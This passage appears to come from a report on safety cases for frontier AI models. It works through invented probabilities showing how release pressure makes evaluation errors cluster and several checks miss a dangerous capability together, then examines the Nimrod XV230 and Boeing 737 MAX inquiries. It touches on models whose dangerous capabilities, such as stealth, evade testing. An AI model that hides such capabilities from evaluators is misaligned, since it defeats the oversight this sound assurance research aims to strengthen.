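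### An invented example with six subclaims

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that release pressure is present in 30 per cent of assessments. Each of the six subclaims holds with probability 0.98 without pressure and 0.80 with it. The subclaims are otherwise independent.

Barrett and colleagues' panel of language models gave 66 per cent for "evaluators may bias tasks under pressure". That figure cannot replace any of these inputs, partly because it only illustrates a procedure and concerns a template that nobody had yet tried to repair. Barrett and colleagues found the panel's probabilities better calibrated than human forecasts on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. But those questions had known answers, whereas nobody has counted how often evaluators bias their tasks.

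On average, a subclaim in the invented example holds with probability 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.926. An assessor who knows this average and treats the subclaims as independent multiplies it by itself six times and gets 0.63. The true figure requires a separate calculation for each situation:

| | No pressure (70%) | Pressure (30%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A given subclaim holds | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.926 |
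| All six hold | 0.98⁶ = 0.886 | 0.80⁶ = 0.262 | 0.70 |

The overall chance is 0.7 × 0.886 + 0.3 × 0.262, or 0.70, which is higher than 0.63. With the averages fixed, a shared cause makes it more likely that all the subclaims hold.

When release pressure makes errors cluster, more assessments are free of error than if the same number of errors fell independently. Among 1,000 assessments with six subclaims each, about 444 subclaims will be false in either case. If the errors fall independently, about 370 assessments contain at least one false subclaim. If pressure clusters them, many fall in the same assessments and only about 301 are affected. The same effect appears when an assessor works through the subclaims in order. The first holds with probability 0.926, but each one that holds makes it a little less likely that pressure was present, so after five have held, the sixth holds with probability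 0.956.

Because the errors bunch together, about 30 of the 1,000 assessments contain three or more false subclaims, compared with about 7 if the errors were independent. One false subclaim may be harmless, since a model can be weak even if its pass mark was badly chosen, but three in the same assessment undermine most of its argument.

### Where the damage comes from

The developer becomes overconfident because its assessors use the wrong probability for each subclaim. They may have learned from calmer projects that such work is reliable 98 per cent of the time, and they may not notice that the latest work was worse. Graduate students who tested software under time pressure did not notice either. Assessors who use 0.98 for each subclaim calculate a 0.886 probability that all six hold. The true probability is 0.70 across all assessments and 0.262 in a rushed one.

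Adding up the doubts about the subclaims does not correct for release pressure. Six doubts of 2 per cent add up to 12 per cent, which would put confidence that all six subclaims are true at 0.88 or higher. This lower bound holds however the subclaims are connected, but it depends on the individual doubts being accurate, and pressure has made all of them too small.

Treating the subclaims as independent therefore lowers the answer from 0.70 to 0.63, while ignoring the effect of pressure on each subclaim raises it from 0.63 to 0.886. A reviewer who objects only that the subclaims are "not independent" has found the smaller of the two errors, and correcting it would make the developer look safer. It is more useful to ask whether the team estimated its reliability under the conditions in which it did the work.

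### Checks that must all miss

A shared cause does much more direct harm when several checks look for the same problem. Suppose a model has a dangerous capability that the developer's own tests, an internal review and an outside tester could each reveal. It goes unnoticed only if all three miss it. In another invented example, pressure is again present 30 per cent of the time, and each check misses the capability with probability 0.05 without pressure and 0.40 with pressure.

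On average, a check misses the capability with probability 0.155. All three checks miss it with probability 0.7 × 0.05³ + 0.3 × 0.40³, or 0.019. This is about five times the probability if the checks were independent, which is 0.155³, or 0.0037. Nearly all of the 0.019 comes from the rushed assessments, which are 30% of the total. An assessor who used the unpressured figure of 0.05 for each check would expect a complete miss about once in 8,000 dangerous models, but the true rate is about once in 52.

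In both examples, a shared cause makes the same outcome on every item more likely. It raises the chance that all the subclaims are true, which the developer wants, and the chance that all the checks miss, which the developer fears. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly multiply the doubts when two methods support one claim. In their example, testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an automated analysis gives 90 per cent. Multiplying doubts of 5 and 10 per cent leaves 0.5 per cent, so confidence rises to 99.5 per cent. They then multiply this by their confidence that the two methods are diverse and independent. If that is only 90 per cent, the result falls to 89.5 per cent, which is less than testing gave alone. This last step is harsher than necessary, because a second method that completely overlaps the first leaves confidence unchanged.

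Engineers who design backup systems have dealt with this problem for decades. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) defines a common cause failure as the concurrent failure of two or more components through a shared cause and a coupling mechanism, the link that lets one cause affect them all. Such failures can undo the benefit of having spare components. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* (Rausand and Lundteigen) credits the nuclear industry with leading the work on them since a 1975 reactor safety study. The simplest measure is the beta-factor, β, the fraction of a component's failure rate that comes from common causes, with the rest coming from random failures of that component (ReliaSoft, *The Beta Factor Method*). The model crudely assumes that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs (PTC, *Beta Factor Model*). If two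 pumps each fail 1 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 demands. With a β of 10 per cent, both fail about once in 1,000. For the three checks above, a β of roughly 11 per cent would produce the same 0.019.

The beta-factor model fits a fault in shared testing software better than it fits release pressure, because a tight deadline only makes each check more likely to fail. Still, the comparison shows that a small amount of sharing can remove most of the benefit of extra checks.

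### Dividing the work among separate teams

The same arithmetic applies to a shared evaluation team if we replace release pressure with a blind spot that any team has a 30 per cent chance of having, and keep the other figures. If one team produces the evidence for all six subclaims, the probability that they all hold is 0.70. If six teams take one subclaim each and their blind spots are unrelated, the probability falls to 0.63, because there are more chances for at least one team to be wrong. Sharing a team makes the three checks less reliable, however. The probability that all three miss the capability is 0.019 if one team runs them and 0.0037 if three separate teams do.

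A developer with a second team should therefore have it check subclaims the first team has already covered. If the two teams divide the six subclaims, only one team checks each. In this model, that makes the complete argument slightly less likely to hold, although a real team might do better work with fewer subclaims.

In practice, the gain from duplicate checks is also smaller than one would expect from the 0.0037 figure. Separate teams can still make the same mistakes, as the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment did, and outside challengers may face the same launch date.

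### What one discovered error implies

If an assessor treats subclaims as independent, an error in one is not evidence about the others. Staff can correct it and leave the rest of the assessment unchanged. If a shared cause is possible, the error is evidence about the conditions in which the team worked.

Suppose a reviewer of the six subclaims finds that the pass marks are wrong. Of 1,000 assessments, 300 are rushed, and 60 of those have wrong pass marks, as do 14 of the 700 that are not rushed. So 60 of the 74 assessments with this error are rushed, and finding it raises the probability that the assessment was rushed from 0.30 to 0.81. The chance that another given subclaim is wrong rises from 0.074 to about 0.17.

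Correcting the pass marks does not restore confidence in the other five subclaims. Before the review, the probability that all five held was 0.73. Afterwards it is 0.44, even if the new pass marks are perfect. An assessor who assumed independence would have put it at 0.68 both before and after. In this example, a reviewer who finds one error has good reason to recheck the rest of the assessment, starting with the work the team did under the same deadline.

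A clean result is much weaker evidence against pressure than an error is for it. If the reviewer finds that the pass marks are right, the probability of pressure falls only from 0.30 to 0.26, because most subclaims hold even in a rushed assessment. The probability also depends on how the reviewer found the error. If the reviewer examined all six subclaims and found exactly one false, the five sound ones count as evidence against pressure, and the probability of pressure is 0.61.

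These results depend on how much worse the work gets under pressure. In the example, pressure raises the chance that a subclaim is wrong from 2 per cent to 20. If it raised the chance only to 4 per cent, finding one error would raise the probability of pressure to 0.46, and the chance that another given subclaim is wrong would rise only from 2.6 to 2.9 per cent. It would then be reasonable to correct only the one mistake.

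### Using the model without knowing the inputs

Nobody knows the real inputs. No developer has published how often its assessments are rushed or how often the subclaims of past safety cases proved false. According to Shorthill and colleagues, most models of common cause failure rely on operational data. Pump operators collect such data by recording breakdowns, but evaluators may never learn that they missed a capability.

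Invented numbers can also do harm if people forget where they came from. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up shortly after launch in 1986. Engineers had serious concerns about how its rubber seals would perform in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty. An executive who reads that a model's safety case scored 0.70 might make the same mistake.

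The evidence behind an inability argument can also be weak even without release pressure. Under Assurance 2.0, assessors should weigh evidence by how far it should change their minds, for example by comparing how likely a result is if the claim is true and if it is false. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reports that a 2026 analysis by Barrett and co-authors did this for an inability argument from Google DeepMind. In that analysis, the proxy tasks only weakly confirmed the argument's stronger claims, such as that the AI cannot match the best humans at stealth.

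Release pressure can weaken the evidence from a single test without changing the reported result. Suppose a harmless model always gets a clean result. If the test misses a dangerous capability 5 per cent of the time, a clean result is 20 times as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one. If release pressure raises the miss rate to 40 per cent, a clean result is only 2.5 times as likely.

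Quantifying a full safety case would also take time that a rushed team lacks. For a case of about 350 parts, Diemert and Weber estimate 14 hours of work with one method based on Bayesian networks, and up to 971 decisions if the software supplies no default values. They assumed how long each decision takes rather than measuring it, so the actual time could be quite different.

The model in this section is much smaller, with only three inputs. If the subclaims are independent apart from one shared condition that makes all of them less reliable, the probability that all of them hold is never below the product of their average probabilities, whatever the values of the inputs. The same is true of the probability that all the checks miss. The inputs affect only the size of the gap.

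The model also allows rough comparisons between remedies. The table changes one input of the six-subclaim example at a time:

| Change | Chance that all six hold |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Pressure affects only subclaims 4 to 6 | 0.76 |
| Work done without pressure is flawless (1.00, up from 0.98) | 0.78 |
| Work done under pressure is better (0.90, up from 0.80) | 0.78 |
| Pressure is half as common (15%) | 0.79 |
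| Pressure never occurs | 0.89 |

Even if pressure does not affect the threats, tasks and pass marks, the chance that the whole argument holds rises only to 0.76. Halving how often pressure occurs helps slightly more than removing every error from work done without it. Other inputs could change that ranking, and the developer can test them in a few minutes.

Bloomfield and Rushby defend this kind of exploration in their example of a shared cause, where programmers write a program and testers work out the expected test results from the same specification. A mistake in the specification can make the program wrong and also cause it to pass the tests. They admit that their probabilities were "plucked from the air" and argue that the relationships matter more than the values. By changing the inputs, they found that the source of the expected results was a weak point and that checking the specification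 before testing would help.

An executive could use the six-subclaim model similarly by asking the evaluators for two estimates for each subclaim, one for an ordinary schedule and one for the schedule they actually had. The executive should use the estimate for the actual schedule. If the two estimates are the same, the evaluators should be able to explain why the deadline made no difference.

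## The Nimrod inquiry: a safety case undermined by one shared assumption

Nobody has counted how often the claims in a safety case turn out to be false together, but investigators have examined one failed safety case in detail. In September 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire in flight, about eighteen months after three organisations had finished a safety case for the fleet. An inquiry found errors throughout the case. It blamed them largely on a belief shared by people in all three organisations, and found that the independent adviser had approved the work without reading it.

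### The fire on XV230

On 2 September 2006 the RAF's Nimrod XV230 was lost on a surveillance mission over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft, a derivative of the De Havilland Comet, had been in service since 1969. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, a summary by an aviation consultancy, the crew took on fuel from a tanker aircraft and eleven minutes later received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. Within a minute the fire had breached the hull. The crew turned towards Kandahar, but radio contact ended five minutes after the first warning, and a Harrier pilot flying above them reported that the Nimrod had exploded.

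An RAF Board of Inquiry concluded that fuel had probably escaped during the refuelling and ignited on a very hot air duct. In December 2007 the Defence Secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister with long experience of aviation cases, to examine the wider causes. He was to review the arrangements for keeping the Nimrod safe since 1979, including its safety case, and to assess who was responsible for any failures and how the ministry compiled safety cases in general. The government published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in October 2009.

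Haddon-Cave agreed about the duct and thought the fuel most likely came from a tank that overflowed during refuelling. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design, told reporters that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. If Haddon-Cave was right, no part of the aircraft had broken. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, published by the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that the ministry set up after his review, notes that the duct and the fuel valve both worked as designed. Checking for faulty parts would therefore not have revealed the danger, which was that the design let fuel reach a hot duct.

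Engineers had created that danger in three steps, fitting the duct in about 1969, connecting it to an extra air-conditioning unit in about 1979, and installing permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The safety case was the best chance to consider all three changes together.

### Three organisations and one safety case

Work on the safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. Regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, after the work had begun.

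BAE Systems carried out Phases 1 and 2, in which its engineers listed the hazards, assessed them and reported the results. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did Phase 3, deciding how serious the outstanding risks were. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

Haddon-Cave writes in his executive summary, which a training firm has reprinted as the *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, that BAE finished its work with 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Work on the open hazards was unfinished, and the unclassified ones had no risk category. The two groups overlap, so together they cover less than 70 per cent of the hazards. Hazard H73, a fire caused by the hot-air duct, was in both. The project team later rated it "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave says it plainly was not.

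The Military Aviation Authority lists further errors, all of them about the compartment where the fire started or the fuel that fed it:

| Part of the argument | Claim in the safety case | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | The compartment had fire detection and suppression | It had neither |
| Use | The hot-air duct operated only during engine start | It routinely operated throughout flight |
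| Condition | Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition elsewhere |
| Likelihood | A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings were leaking about 30 times a year in 1988 |
| Fuel sources | The danger from a nearby fuel valve was missing | Crews had already seen the valve expel fuel during refuelling |

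The safety case's leak rate was far too low. If it applied to a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would have required 30 million flying hours, or more than 3,000 Nimrods flying day and night. The safety case understated the risk from both the valve and the couplings, so its errors matter whichever account of the fuel's source is correct.

All five errors made the aircraft look safer than it was. This is partly hindsight, since investigators looking into a fire have less reason to report mistakes that exaggerated the danger. The errors are still good evidence of a common cause, because they concern separate facts, and correcting one would not have corrected the others. Someone could have checked the first by looking inside the compartment, the second by asking a flight crew, and the fourth by reading the maintenance records.

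### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave's main explanation is that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork. In a later speech, *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) included "prior assumptions of safety" among the faults of military safety cases in general.

The assumption damaged almost every part of the argument, because people who think they already know the answer have little reason to search for new hazards, visit the aircraft or question a reassuring number. It was the only cause discussed here that affected all three organisations, both the companies and the ministry, and it weakened the checks as well as the work being checked.

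Thirty years of flying was evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it seemed. The permanent refuelling equipment had existed for only about half that time. Haddon-Cave later told the *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference* that the RAF had begun using the Nimrod much more heavily in the late 1990s, over places such as Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, while the aircraft were ageing. The fleet had also lost at least three aircraft to other causes. In one case, electrical and mechanical failures led to a punctured fuel tank and a fire that the crew could not put out.

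New evidence did not change the belief either. In November 2004, four months before the safety case was complete, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave writes that this should have been a "wake up call".

Some of the errors have a simpler explanation. The Military Aviation Authority attributes the mistake about the duct's use to a lack of advice from the people who flew the aircraft, and the mistake about leaks partly to a lack of advice from those who maintained it. Staff at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, did not know that the safety case existed, and the full text was available only on one computer terminal at a BAE site. The two explanations are compatible, because a team that believes the aircraft is safe may see no need to consult its mechanics. But we cannot tell from the errors alone which mattered more, because a team with no opinion about the Nimrod's safety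 could also have copied an outdated statement from a design document.

An honest analysis might also have been unwelcome. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York whose article Haddon-Cave recommended, warned about safety cases written after a design is final. If one uncovers a serious problem, the choices are an expensive redesign, limits on the system's use, or what he called an "apologetic" safety case that makes the best of poor evidence. After the accident the ministry stopped refuelling Nimrods in the air. Stopping in 2004 would have restricted an aircraft that the RAF needed for two wars.

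### Hurried work at BAE Systems

Haddon-Cave found that BAE had planned and managed Phases 1 and 2 poorly, that "work was rushed" and that "corners were cut". These phases supplied the facts about the aircraft, the analysis of each hazard and the risk categories, and he found errors in all of them. They also produced the unfinished list of hazards, which included H73. Later stages depended on this material, so some of the problems passed from one stage to the next, and the project team had to judge a fire risk that BAE had never properly assessed.

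Some of the work was rushed even though the safety case took four years overall. Haddon-Cave's executive summary does not link the rush to a particular deadline. It lists poor planning first among the faults, so BAE may have run short of time through its own mismanagement.

At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had completed the task. Haddon-Cave concluded that the company deliberately concealed from its customer how many hazards were still open or unclassified. This was worse than a rushed team failing to notice its own mistakes, but the result was similar for the people approving the work, because the safety case seemed more complete than it was.

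### Cost-cutting at the ministry

*Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's review, describes the ministry after the government's Strategic Defence Review of 1998. The part of the ministry that supported equipment in service had to cut its output costs by 20 per cent in about five years. Alongside the cuts, the ministry went through a stream of reorganisations, abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF and stopped carrying out full airworthiness audits. A former senior officer told Haddon-Cave's review that careers had once depended on mastering airworthiness, but that by 2004 they depended on controlling the budget.

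These pressures mainly affected the project team's parts of the safety case, which were managing the contractor, rating the outstanding risks and approving the result. The team's leader had an unusually wide job and also had to deliver the savings, support operations in Iraq and Afghanistan, and keep old aircraft flying because their replacement was late. Haddon-Cave found that the leader and a senior colleague gave the safety case materially less attention than it needed, left it to a relatively junior person without enough supervision, and did not check BAE's work properly. The leader told the review that he had felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a layer of senior oversight above him.

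The ministry's cuts do not explain why BAE's engineers got facts about the aircraft wrong, but the two problems made each other worse because BAE delivered unfinished work to a customer that had too little time to read it. Haddon-Cave says the pressures go "some way to explaining" the officers' failures but do not excuse them.

### Why the independent adviser did not stop it

QinetiQ was a separate company from BAE Systems, and its job was to advise the ministry. Haddon-Cave's summary mentions no stake that QinetiQ had in the outcome. Yet its representatives approved the safety case without having read any of BAE's reports, in breach of the relevant regulations and standards.

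One reason is that nobody had settled QinetiQ's role. Haddon-Cave criticises the company for never clarifying it, and the project team for failing to follow its own safety plan and not properly appointing an independent safety adviser to audit the case. The word "independent" might have led each side to assume that the other had arranged a thorough check.

QinetiQ also relied on what BAE chose to tell it. According to Haddon-Cave, it sent an inadequately briefed person to the critical handover meeting, and its staff asked no intelligent questions at the meetings. BAE's misleading account partly excuses QinetiQ, but the unfinished hazards were in the reports, and finding them did not require technical brilliance. Because 40 per cent of the hazards were open, a reviewer who picked ten at random would have had only about a 0.6 per cent chance (0.6¹⁰) of seeing no open ones. It is therefore hard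 to blame the failure on lack of time, since even a rushed reviewer could have read ten entries.

Nobody made even this small effort, probably because everyone believed the aircraft was safe. The Military Aviation Authority writes that all the organisations involved assumed the Nimrod was safe, and Haddon-Cave calls QinetiQ's approach "fundamentally lax and compliant". A reviewer who expects a good result and hears from the contractor that the work is finished will see little reason to open the reports.

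The ministry therefore relied on two outside companies and its own project team, but the aircraft was examined only once. If the second and third reviewers accept whatever the first one reports, the chance that all three miss a danger equals the chance that the first one misses it. Their signatures may even do harm by making the case look more thoroughly checked than it was.

Haddon-Cave found similar weaknesses in audits of safety cases generally. He cited a former railway inspector, who had told an earlier inquiry that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Kelly added that organisations recognise the skill needed to write a safety case but often overlook the skill needed to criticise one.

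The review itself suggests that independence depends more on what reviewers do than on their institutional ties. The London Review of Books noted that the review had no statutory powers, worked in Ministry of Defence premises and had some staff on loan from the ministry. QinetiQ looks more independent on paper, but the review examined the evidence and reached damning conclusions. The comparison is not entirely fair to QinetiQ, because by 2007 everyone knew that something had gone terribly wrong, and Haddon-Cave's job was to find out what.

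### Disputes over blame and dates

Two self-published articles argue that Haddon-Cave blamed the wrong people. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)* traces the ministry's failings to a policy that the RAF adopted in 1987 and issued in January 1988, and accuses Haddon-Cave of disregarding audits and reports that showed this. On this account, the project team's leader deserves some credit for commissioning a safety case when he found that earlier staff had not kept one up to date, as they should have. *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, on the same website, argues that the officers Haddon-Cave named had no right of reply. It also claims that the RAF made three consecutive cuts of 28 per cent to its direct airworthiness budget from 1991. If each cut applied to what was left, the budget would have fallen by nearly two thirds, far more than the 20 per cent savings Haddon-Cave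 emphasised.

Neither article has had the scrutiny of an official inquiry, but the review's own evidence gives some support to the earlier date. On 24 July 1998, an RAF team that had inspected the Nimrod force reported low staffing, declining experience and overstretch. The cuts that followed that year's defence review could not yet have had much effect. Officials dismissed the team's concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Aerossurance, which is otherwise sympathetic to the review, also thinks Haddon-Cave poorly justified his claim that the ministry's adoption of "business" principles contributed to the loss.

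These objections weaken the review as a judgement on individuals and as a history of the ministry's cuts, but they matter less to the question of common causes. If the cuts began in 1988, the ministry had been under pressure for longer when work on the safety case started in 2001. If the named officers were less to blame than the system around them, a shared condition explains the errors better than personal carelessness does. However, if the second article is right that the later 20 per cent savings had little or no effect on airworthiness, the case that those savings were a cause is weaker. Neither article disputes the strongest evidence in its main argument: the errors about the aircraft, the assumption that it was safe, and QinetiQ's failure to read the reports.

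### What changed afterwards

On the day of publication, the ministry accepted that it had "failed in our duty", in a statement carried by Wired-GOV. Aerossurance counts 90 recommendations in the review. The Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, gave the government's response in the House of Commons in December 2009. UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) lists a new aviation authority, changes to how the ministry managed airworthiness, and a different relationship with industry. The Military Aviation Authority began work in April 2010 and issued its regulations in August 2011.

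Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to bring safety cases in-house rather than hire more outside companies to write or check them. He wanted them kept short, with front-line staff heavily involved and a separate regulator overseeing the system. People who knew the aircraft would then be in charge of the argument, and someone else would have the power to challenge it. He also wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", so that the people writing them would look for danger rather than set out to prove safety, but the regulator kept the old name.

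The Military Aviation Authority reports that, after the reforms, its audits still found that people understood safety cases poorly and that many safety cases collected evidence without an argument linking it to a conclusion. It commissioned a study, completed in 2016, which recommended that the regulator endorse the work at key stages and before an aircraft joined the military register. The Authority has since added the recommendations it considered appropriate to its rules and guidance. In September 2026, twenty years after the accident, the ministry's equipment organisation, Defence Equipment & Support, published *Remembering Nimrod XV230*. In it, Stephen Wilcock, a director of engineering, wrote that his staff faced "significant resource challenges" and warned that these must not distract them from safety.

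## The Boeing 737 MAX inquiries: schedule pressure and delegated certification

Unlike the Nimrod, an old aircraft flown by the same ministry that approved its safety case, the Boeing 737 MAX was a new airliner that a separate regulator, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had to certify before it could carry passengers. Two 737 MAXs still crashed within five months of each other. Congressional investigators blamed Boeing and the FAA, but a government-appointed panel judged the certification system much more favorably.

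### Two crashes and one piece of software

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing another 157, for a total of 346. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that the same new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), played a role in both crashes. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. When a sensor on the nose showed the aircraft pointing too steeply into the oncoming air, MCAS moved the tail surface to push the nose down. It acted on readings from only one of the aircraft's two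 such sensors. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight, until the pilots lost control.

### Competing with the A320neo

Boeing developed the MAX under heavy financial pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. Managers put a countdown clock in the conference room where the programme's leaders held their reviews. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, told the House committee that the clock was an "excitement generator", but he also said that there was a schedule to meet and that one of the team's mantras was "the value of a day". The clock counted down to the aircraft's first power-up in the factory and its first flight in January 2016. Both came more than a year before certification, so the clock is evidence that managers cared about the schedule, but it is not evidence that they rushed the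 final safety checks.

In 2012 Boeing saved money by cutting 2,000 work hours from the tests that check whether changes to the 737 MAX's electronics have broken anything. It also considered cutting 3,000 hours from flight test support and 8,000 from its engineering simulator.

Boeing also wanted pilots who flew the previous model, the 737 NG, to switch to the MAX without simulator training. The chief project engineer, Michael Teal, described this as a "design objective". Under a contract signed in December 2011, Boeing had to take at least $1 million off the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 to $15 million on each MAX, so a $1 million discount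 would have cut the profit on each aircraft by about 7 or 8 per cent.

The training goal affected the design. In 2013 Boeing considered adding synthetic airspeed, a backup already fitted to its 787 that estimates speed from satellite positioning, wind, the aircraft's angle and other data. It would have helped pilots if the ordinary speed instruments failed. It also used the same nose sensors as MCAS, so losing it could have warned pilots that a sensor was faulty. A technical pilot objected that it would drastically change an emergency checklist that pilots have to memorise. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because the FAA might have required simulator training for it.

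Synthetic airspeed might not have prevented either crash. The House committee says only that it could have given the Lion Air crew another clue, and the Ethiopian crew correctly diagnosed the problem without it.

The factory was also under schedule pressure. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the plant that assembled the MAX, warned that worker fatigue and the production schedule were harming quality, and asked for a temporary halt. Boeing did not slow production. His warning came more than a year after certification, and the committee found no evidence that the problems he described contributed to either crash.

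### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to decide on its behalf whether parts of a new aircraft's design meet the rules. Boeing calls these employees "authorized representatives". Boeing pays them and the FAA oversees their work, with a detailed audit every two years. Boeing had 1,399 of them, about 1,000 in engineering, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), written by five aviation experts whom the Transportation Secretary appointed.

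The argument for delegation is that the manufacturer's engineers know the product best and the FAA can focus on the riskiest parts. Canada and Europe also delegate some of this work. For the MAX, the FAA first kept 58 of the 93 certification plans, then handed over more as it grew comfortable with the design. It kept responsibility for reviewing the flight controls, including MCAS, for several years.

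An authorised representative has divided loyalties, since a finding that satisfies the regulator may upset the representative's managers. Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, and a whistleblower gave the results to the House committee. Of those who responded, 39 per cent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. People who felt pressured may have been more likely to answer, or more afraid to, and the figures don't show whether anyone gave in to the pressure. Still, Boeing had little reason to exaggerate the problem in its own survey.

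The committee also documented four occasions during the MAX programme when representatives failed to act in the FAA's interests, though it accepted that not all of these failures broke FAA rules.

### Ten seconds in a simulator

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a flight simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The slow response might have been an outlier, and Boeing could have tested more pilots to find out. The House committee concluded that Boeing essentially explained the result away.

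Boeing continued to assume that pilots would react in time, and several other judgements depended on that assumption. Boeing and the FAA reasoned that a faulty MCAS would look to the crew like a runaway stabilizer, in which the tail surface moves without a command. Pilots already train for this and have a checklist for it. As the special committee explains, Boeing therefore rated a false activation as less hazardous than a runaway stabilizer. Engineers analyse a failure more thoroughly when they expect it to be more severe, so the rating also reduced the scrutiny of MCAS. The FAA concluded that pilots needed no extra training or procedures for MCAS.

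Several people had chances to catch the mistake:

- In June 2013 Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, the speed trim. The minutes warned that emphasising a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed to the plan.
- In 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing delivered the aircraft with MCAS still relying on one.
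- In March 2016 Leverkuhn and Teal approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed. Boeing did not re-evaluate the system or analyse how it might fail after the change. Within hours it asked the FAA to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.
- In June 2016, after a test flight, a representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings. Colleagues, particularly the test pilots, discounted them.

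The ten-second result appeared in at least six internal Boeing documents on MCAS's requirements between 2015 and 2018, including one dated 30 March 2016, the day Boeing asked for the change to the manual. At least four representatives knew of it, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Teal told the committee that when he approved the redesign he did not know about the test result, MCAS's reliance on one sensor or its potential to activate repeatedly. He said he had relied on his engineers' advice.

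The FAA's own tests did not reveal the problem either. Boeing and the FAA flew the aircraft with MCAS working properly and with it switched off, but FAA rules did not require tests that combined a mechanical fault with a human error. The combination that mattered was a false sensor reading followed by a slow response.

The assumption about pilots had some basis. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS misfired on the same aircraft with a different crew. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the others to cut power to the tail surface, and they landed safely. But the captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew never learned of it. In January 2020 Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. According to a New York Times report that the committee cites, recent simulator tests had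 shown that pilots were not using the right emergency procedures.

### Pressure or a shared assumption?

There is little evidence that a shortage of time caused the MCAS errors. Certification took five years, the short end of the FAA's usual five to eight. The House committee identifies no fault that the 2,000 lost hours of testing would have caught, and the factory's problems arose after the FAA had approved the design.

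The evidence is much better for a different commercial pressure, the wish to avoid simulator training. This wish favoured a particular finding however long the work took. The 2013 minutes record it as a reason for describing MCAS as part of an existing system, and emails from the same year record it as an objection to synthetic airspeed. These decisions concerned separate systems, and reversing one would not have reversed the other, so the training goal was a common cause. It may also explain why Boeing removed MCAS from the manual, although the committee could not establish whether the company had coordinated its removal request with the redesign.

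The error about reaction times probably began as an honest assumption. The four-second figure came from the regulator's own guidance, so a manufacturer with no commercial worries might have used it too, and an FAA engineer checking the work would have had little reason to object. The mistakes in the hazard rating, the depth of analysis and the training decision then followed from it, so they are weaker evidence of a common cause than the same number of independent mistakes would be.

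The commercial goal probably mattered more after the 2012 test produced evidence against the assumption, because taking the result seriously could have led the FAA to require simulator training. A company that wants a particular answer can accept a mistaken assumption in good faith and then be slow to correct it.

The MAX was supposed to warn pilots when its two nose sensors disagreed, but the alert did not work on more than 80 per cent of the fleet because the software had tied it to an optional display. Boeing missed the fault in a July 2015 test, which may have been a simple testing mistake, and noticed it in August 2017. Its response is harder to excuse, because it planned to wait until 2020 to fix the alert, alongside the launch of another version of the MAX, and did not tell airlines until after the first crash.

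### Replies from Boeing, the FAA and the special committee

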